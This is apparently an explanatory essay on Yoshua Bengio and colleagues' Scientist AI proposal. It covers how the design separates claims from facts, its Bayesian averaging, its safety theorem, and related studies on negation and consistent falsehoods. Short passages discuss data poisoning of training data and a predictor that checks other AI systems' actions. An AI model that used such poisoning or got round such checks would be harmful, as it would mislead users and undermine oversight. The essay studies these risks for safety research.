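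The agents in *rTaste* searched for and read background material while designing their experiments, but this made no measurable difference to their forecasts for experiments that nobody had yet run. Their Brier score was 0.006 better than that of the same model when it had seen only the original paper and the agents' registered plans (95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). Averaging the forecasts of six models that had also seen only the paper and the plans helped more, giving a score of 0.179 compared with the agents' 0.192.

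## Scientist AI: separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

BIRD and the Model Synthesis Architecture calculate the probability of a conclusion, but they assume the facts in the question are true. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, would assign probabilities to facts too. If a web page stated that the Victoria Bridge opened in 1962, Scientist AI would learn only that the page contains this claim. It would then estimate how likely the year is to be right.

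Bengio's main aim is safety. He wants an AI system that predicts and explains events without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that people can use it to check other AI systems' proposed actions. Such a check is only useful if the probabilities behind it are trustworthy.

### From a world model to a single Predictor

*Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (Bengio and Hu, 2023) describes reasoning as a combination of knowledge and inference. A world model holds knowledge of how the world works, and an inference machine uses it to answer questions. In a large language model, one network does both jobs, which Bengio and Hu considered a major weakness.

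They use the game of Go to explain why the world model and the inference machine should differ in size. Go has only a few rules, so a world model of the game can be small, but playing like a champion takes a very large network. A network that large could easily learn accidental patterns if trained on limited data. With a separate world model, the inference machine can practise on an unlimited supply of questions and check its answers against the world model, so it can be large without this risk. The world model could be another neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question, so it doesn't have to be a database.

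Bengio and Hu also thought that scale alone was unlikely to make models reliable. Undivided models have since become much more accurate (GPT-5 without search made fewer factual errors than o3 did with it), which weakens this part of their case. But they are still right that several world models can fit the same limited data, and that a system relying on just one of them can be confidently wrong.

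Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned the idea into a research plan for a "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate many theories of cause and effect, and weight each one by how well it explains the data $D$ and how short it is. To find the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the inference machine would average over the theories $T$:

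$$P(Y\mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X, T)$$

Suppose two theories of how cables wear explain a bridge's inspection records equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the longer theory gets 20% and the shorter one 80%. Under the shorter theory, the bridge has a 90% chance of needing new cables before 2040, and under the longer one, 40%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. A network that used only the shorter theory would report 90%.

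The 2025 paper also explains why good calibration on text isn't enough. A model could predict exactly how often people write that AI will never surpass humans without estimating whether they are right. Telling the model to write only true statements doesn't solve this, because it learned from what people wrote, and people given that instruction still lie or make mistakes. The system therefore has to treat the truth of a statement as a hidden cause of what people say.

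Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at the research organization LawZero, made the distinction between "someone said X" and "X is true" central to the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The main component is now a single network, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Theories of cause and effect still define the right answer, but no separate module has to store them. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to consider.

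The 2023 essay separated a store of knowledge from the machinery that uses it. The 2026 design instead separates two kinds of statement, and the Predictor's weights hold both the knowledge and the machinery, much as in an ordinary language model. An engineer who found a wrong opening year would therefore have no entry to correct, unlike in MYCIN or the Limited Memory models' database, but could supply a better source with the question or add it to the data for the next training run.

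### Turning sources into records

Before training, a program would rewrite all the source material as two kinds of records, observations and claims. Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualization. An observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A claim, which the paper calls a communication act, records who said something, where and when. The program would treat material as a claim unless there was good reason not to. Records for the bridge might look like this:

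| Statement | Kind | What the system takes as certain |
|---|---|---|
| The city's website stated in May 2024: "The Victoria Bridge opened in 1962." | Claim | The website said this |
| A program computed 1962 + 70 = 2032. | Observation | The sum is correct |
| The Victoria Bridge opened in 1962. | Hidden statement, not in the data | Nothing; the Predictor estimates its probability |

One of the paper's examples is the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The system would learn that the society said this, but should give the statement itself almost no probability because it conflicts with most other evidence. Greetings and opinions become usable in the same way, because whether a certain person said "Red is the best color" is a matter of fact, even though the sentence itself is neither true nor false as a description of the world.

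The same treatment would suit a user who writes, "I believe that the bridge opened in 1926." The model would record what the user believes and separately estimate when the bridge opened. Ordinary models often miss this distinction.

The line between claims and observations is harder to draw than the table suggests. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many measurements. Elsewhere, the paper says that published scientific theories should count as claims. Measurements also usually reach a training set through someone's report. An engineer who writes that a cable has lost 4% of its thickness is making a claim about a measurement, so the designers would have to decide when to accept such reports as observations.

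Mistakes here would be serious because the system treats its observations as certain. If the program recorded a misprinted year as an observation, the correct calculation would give that year a probability of 1. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and suggest checking the data for suspicious records and abstaining more often. But they give only requirements for this step, not an algorithm that meets them. A developer would have to build one that works on billions of documents before training could start.

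### Combining two sources

Suppose that before reading anything, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.3 to $X$, the statement that the bridge opened in 1962. The city's website would state this in 90% of cases if it were true and in 20% if it were false. After the website states it, the probability is

$$P(X\mid \text{website}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9 + 0.7\times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} = 0.66$$

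A local newspaper is less careful and would state it in 80% of cases if true and 40% if false. If its reporter worked independently of the website, the two sources together give

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.9\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.9\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.2\times 0.4} = \frac{0.216}{0.272} = 0.79$$

If the newspaper copies the website, it will print 1962 whether or not the year is right, so its article leaves the probability at 0.66. Often nobody knows whether a source copied. If there is an even chance that the newspaper did, it is 90% likely to print 1962 when that year is right (halfway between 100% and 80%) and 70% likely when it is wrong, which raises the probability to 0.71.

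| Evidence | Probability that the bridge opened in 1962 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Website | 66% |
| Website and independent newspaper | 79% |
| Website and newspaper that copied it | 66% |
| Website and newspaper that may have copied it | 71% |
| Website and a copy of it, wrongly counted as equally good independent evidence | 90% |

The last row repeats MYCIN's mistake of counting a laboratory report and a note copied from it as separate evidence. Scientist AI could avoid this only if its theories included the possibility of copying. The date and publisher in each record would help, since a page can't have copied a later one, but they don't show that copying took place.

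The Predictor would also have to learn figures such as 90% and 20% for itself. It could compare a source's claims with observations, but for most claims there are none. It would then have to judge sources partly by whether they agree with each other, but sources can also agree because they copy the same mistakes. This may well be hard, since current language models could hardly distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones in one large test.

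### How training would reach the hidden statement

No record contains the statement $X$ itself, so ordinary training on the records would teach the system only to predict what people say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to propose "X is true" as a hidden statement whenever a record shows that someone claimed $X$. The Predictor must give it a probability and use that probability to explain the record. In the bridge example, it would assign a probability of 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 to the website saying 1962. If this were too low or too high across similar records, training would adjust the numbers used to calculate it.

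One record can't determine those numbers. The Predictor would still give this record a probability of 0.41 if it started with a probability of 0.7 for 1962 and gave the website a 50% chance of stating that date if it was true and a 20% chance if it was false (0.35 + 0.06). But after reading the website, it would then give 1962 a probability of 85% instead of 66%.

The paper answers that the numbers have to fit many records at once. The opening year also affects what people write in other languages, photograph captions, engineering reports and anniversary articles about the bridge. A single fact can explain all of these, whereas a system without it would have to explain each separately. Bengio and colleagues infer that the theories with the most weight will usually contain hidden facts, and that the Predictor will learn to use "X is true" in its ordinary meaning. They present both as assumptions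 to test, not as results. The case seems strongest for facts that leave many traces, unlike the hour at which the mayor cut the ribbon, which may appear in one old notice and affect nothing else.

### Direct answers and averaged answers

The trained Predictor can answer a question in one pass, which Bengio and colleagues compare to quick, intuitive thinking. The slower alternative uses the Explainer.

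1. The Explainer proposes a few statements relevant to the question, such as "The bridge opened in 1962."
2. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and randomly marks it true or false according to that probability.
3. The Predictor answers the question, taking those marks as given.
4. The system repeats this and averages the answers.

Suppose the bridge has an 80% chance of needing new cables before 2040 if the recorded year is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. With both the website and the independent newspaper, the Predictor marks the year true in about 794 of 1,000 repetitions. The average chance of needing new cables is then 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.3 = 0.70. With the website alone, that average is 0.63.

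A system that treated 1962 as a settled fact would report 80% in both cases. The design's main attraction for reducing confident errors is that doubt about a source carries through to any conclusion that depends on it. But averaging needs many repetitions to be accurate. With ten, the result would typically be off by about six percentage points, and with 1,000 by less than one.

The system can also return the proposed statements with its answer. For the two bridges with equal 60% forecasts, the explanation could show a probability of 60% for the first bridge's doubtful records and nearly 100% for the second bridge's records. A direct answer would give only the 60% forecast, but with the explanation a user would also know which archive to visit.

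Unlike token probabilities, the probability of a statement doesn't depend on which equivalent wording is used. "The bridge opened in 1962" and "The bridge dates from 1962" can both have a probability of 0.79.

However, the Explainer isn't an independent check on the Predictor, because it selects the statements to consider but the Predictor supplies every probability. If the Predictor gives 1962 a probability of 0.99 on weak evidence, the average will contain the same mistake. The Explainer may also fail to propose that the city replaced the cables in 2005. The Predictor's answer could still account for that possibility, but the explanation wouldn't show whether it did.

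### Accuracy with unlimited computation

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and all the records. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its best value only when the Predictor matches this target on every question. If the training works, more computation should therefore bring the Predictor closer to the posterior.

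The paper's main result on overconfidence concerns "epistemic caution". For one choice of thresholds, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. This follows almost directly from its assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, because every such failure is a gap of more than five percentage points between the two.

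No one can calculate the posterior exactly for a system of this size, and the paper gives no estimate of how close a real Predictor would come. The guarantee also applies to questions in general rather than to each one, so the Predictor can still answer a particular question overconfidently after any finite amount of training. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had used related methods to approximate the posterior over causal theories only in narrow fields with short theories, and had not yet shown that the methods would scale.

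A probability of 70% could therefore have two causes. The evidence may be inconclusive, or the Predictor may not have done enough computation to use it properly. Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish them, which is to ask the Predictor whether the posterior lies between, say, 60% and 80%. The records settle that question completely, so any doubt in the answer comes from limited computation. (The Predictor could be overconfident about this question too.)

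The most important limit is that the paper defines accuracy as closeness to the posterior, which can be wrong. If every surviving source repeats the misprint 1926, the posterior may give that year a probability of 97%. A Predictor that reports 97% is then accurate by the paper's definition, but its users get a confident error that only better evidence could prevent. The paper acknowledges that too little data or bad starting assumptions can make the posterior wrong.

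Much of the 2026 paper leads up to a safety theorem about harm that looks deliberate. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set threshold even behind a safety filter. That chance is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For illustration, if it took 10,000 independent mistakes, each present in 1% of Predictors, the share would be $10^{-20000}$. They expect the multiplier to be small because training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. But nobody can compute either number directly, and the theorem doesn't limit how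 often the Predictor would make ordinary mistakes, such as being confidently wrong about a bridge.

### Training on claims marked as false

The design depends on the Predictor distinguishing "the website said 1962" from "the bridge opened in 1962". *Negation Neglect* (May 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the Predictor will do this by itself. Training on documents that correctly flagged a claim as false raised belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%.

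A Bayesian calculation would correctly treat the warning as evidence against the date. Suppose the probability that the bridge opened in 1926 is 30%, and a careful historian writes that this date is wrong. The historian would write this in 60% of cases if the date were wrong and in 5% if it were right. The probability that the bridge opened in 1926 then falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.42), or about 3%.

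The 2026 paper doesn't discuss this finding, but its proposed training is relevant to it. Ordinary training on documents rewards a model for predicting each word, including the words of the false claim, and doesn't require it to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Scientist AI would have to make that estimate and use it to explain why the historian wrote the warning. A high probability for 1926 would make the warning harder to explain, so training should lower that probability.

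This reply is reasonable, but it describes what the training should achieve. The Predictor would still be a neural network, and the words "the bridge opened in 1926" would appear both in records of what people said and in the hidden statement. Bengio and colleagues regard this shared wording as an advantage because it encourages the network to use one representation for both, which keeps the hidden statement's meaning close to the ordinary one. But this sharing could also let frequent repetition raise the network's estimate that a claim is true, regardless of its label, which would be the error in *Negation Neglect* in a new format.

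In the proposed data, every claim carries a label in a fixed form. The plan is to train the Predictor on this data from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit a tendency to imitate human text. Consistent labels throughout training may be easier to learn than warnings added to ordinary documents, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

### Consistent falsehoods

The other assumption that may be false is that facts explain the data better than falsehoods do. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether ordinary training favours correct answers when the training text contradicts itself. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one set and followed a single false rule for each type of problem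 in another.

Krestnikov added up the probabilities of the correct solution and all the possible errors, then measured the correct solution's share of the total. Comparing it with only one error would have exaggerated any preference for the truth. Suppose an error can take ten forms. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error, but its share of the total is 50%, which shows no preference.

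| Model size | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

(The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The low scores for small models in the middle column don't mean that they preferred errors, since small models also spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training.)

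The largest of these models modestly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. Results were similar in a separate series, whose largest model, with 3.08 billion parameters, preferred the truth to random errors in 56.6% of comparisons and to a consistent false rule in 49.3%. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example writing "Japan" for every "France", models preferred the original paragraph in just under half of the comparisons. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. The model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of those comparisons, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

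An ordinary model also followed the majority. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This matters for facts that many websites copy from one another, because ordinary training would count every repetition, while the Bayesian calculation gives a copy no weight.

These results bear on Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour true statements, which give a shorter explanation of the data as a whole. Krestnikov looked for a similar effect in ordinary training. In one experiment, he made the false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If training favoured shorter explanations, the correct solution's share should have risen with the length of the false rule. In the model with 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. Krestnikov has since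 withdrawn the claim, made in the paper's first version, that longer false systems are at a greater disadvantage.

This doesn't refute the Scientist AI assumption, because Krestnikov's models were trained differently. They learned to predict characters, with no prior that explicitly penalizes long theories and no information about who wrote each solution. They also failed to learn much of the longer rules, so the experiment may not have tested which of two learned rules they would favor. But it does show that developers can't assume a neural network will favor the simpler explanation by default, so the new training objective would have to produce that preference.

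If a false rule in these tests is as short as the true one and appears as often, even a perfect Bayesian system that sees only the solutions has no basis for choosing between them. It should give each about 50%, which is roughly what the models did. A system that stated this probability would be reporting its uncertainty honestly instead of making a confident error.

Scientist AI would have more evidence for a mathematics problem, because it could include a calculator's output as an observation. The false rule would then conflict with a record that the system takes as certain. No such check exists for the opening year of a bridge. Suppose a group of websites falsely gives the year as 1926, with a biography of the engineer and an account of the ceremony that match. The system could discount these pages only if it had evidence about where they came from or independent evidence of the real date.

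Bengio and colleagues partly address this when they discuss data poisoning, which means deliberately putting false material in training data. A poisoned page would count only as evidence that someone made a claim, and the claim would compete with other explanations. They add that this doesn't rule out systematic attacks on the training data, and their argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to mislead the system. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than his and learn from much more varied text.

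### Tests of the proposal

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so there are no figures for Scientist AI's calibration, abstention or confident errors. It lists several tests for a future system. One would ask the Predictor both whether a source made a claim and whether the claim is true, and check that the answers differ where they should. Others would check that translating or rewording a statement doesn't change its probability, and that contradictory statements don't both receive high probabilities.

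They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized records to get early evidence. This would take much less compute than training from scratch, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model would retain patterns it learned from ordinary text.

A small matched comparison would avoid that problem. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on contextualized records, much as Cohen and colleagues did with anonymized text. The training data could include claims that a source marks as false, consistent sets of false claims, and copies of a single unreliable page. The researchers would know which claims were false and could measure each model's confidence in them. To test the whole design, they would also have to train one model with the hidden statements and another on the same records without them, because otherwise any improvement might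 come from the labels alone.
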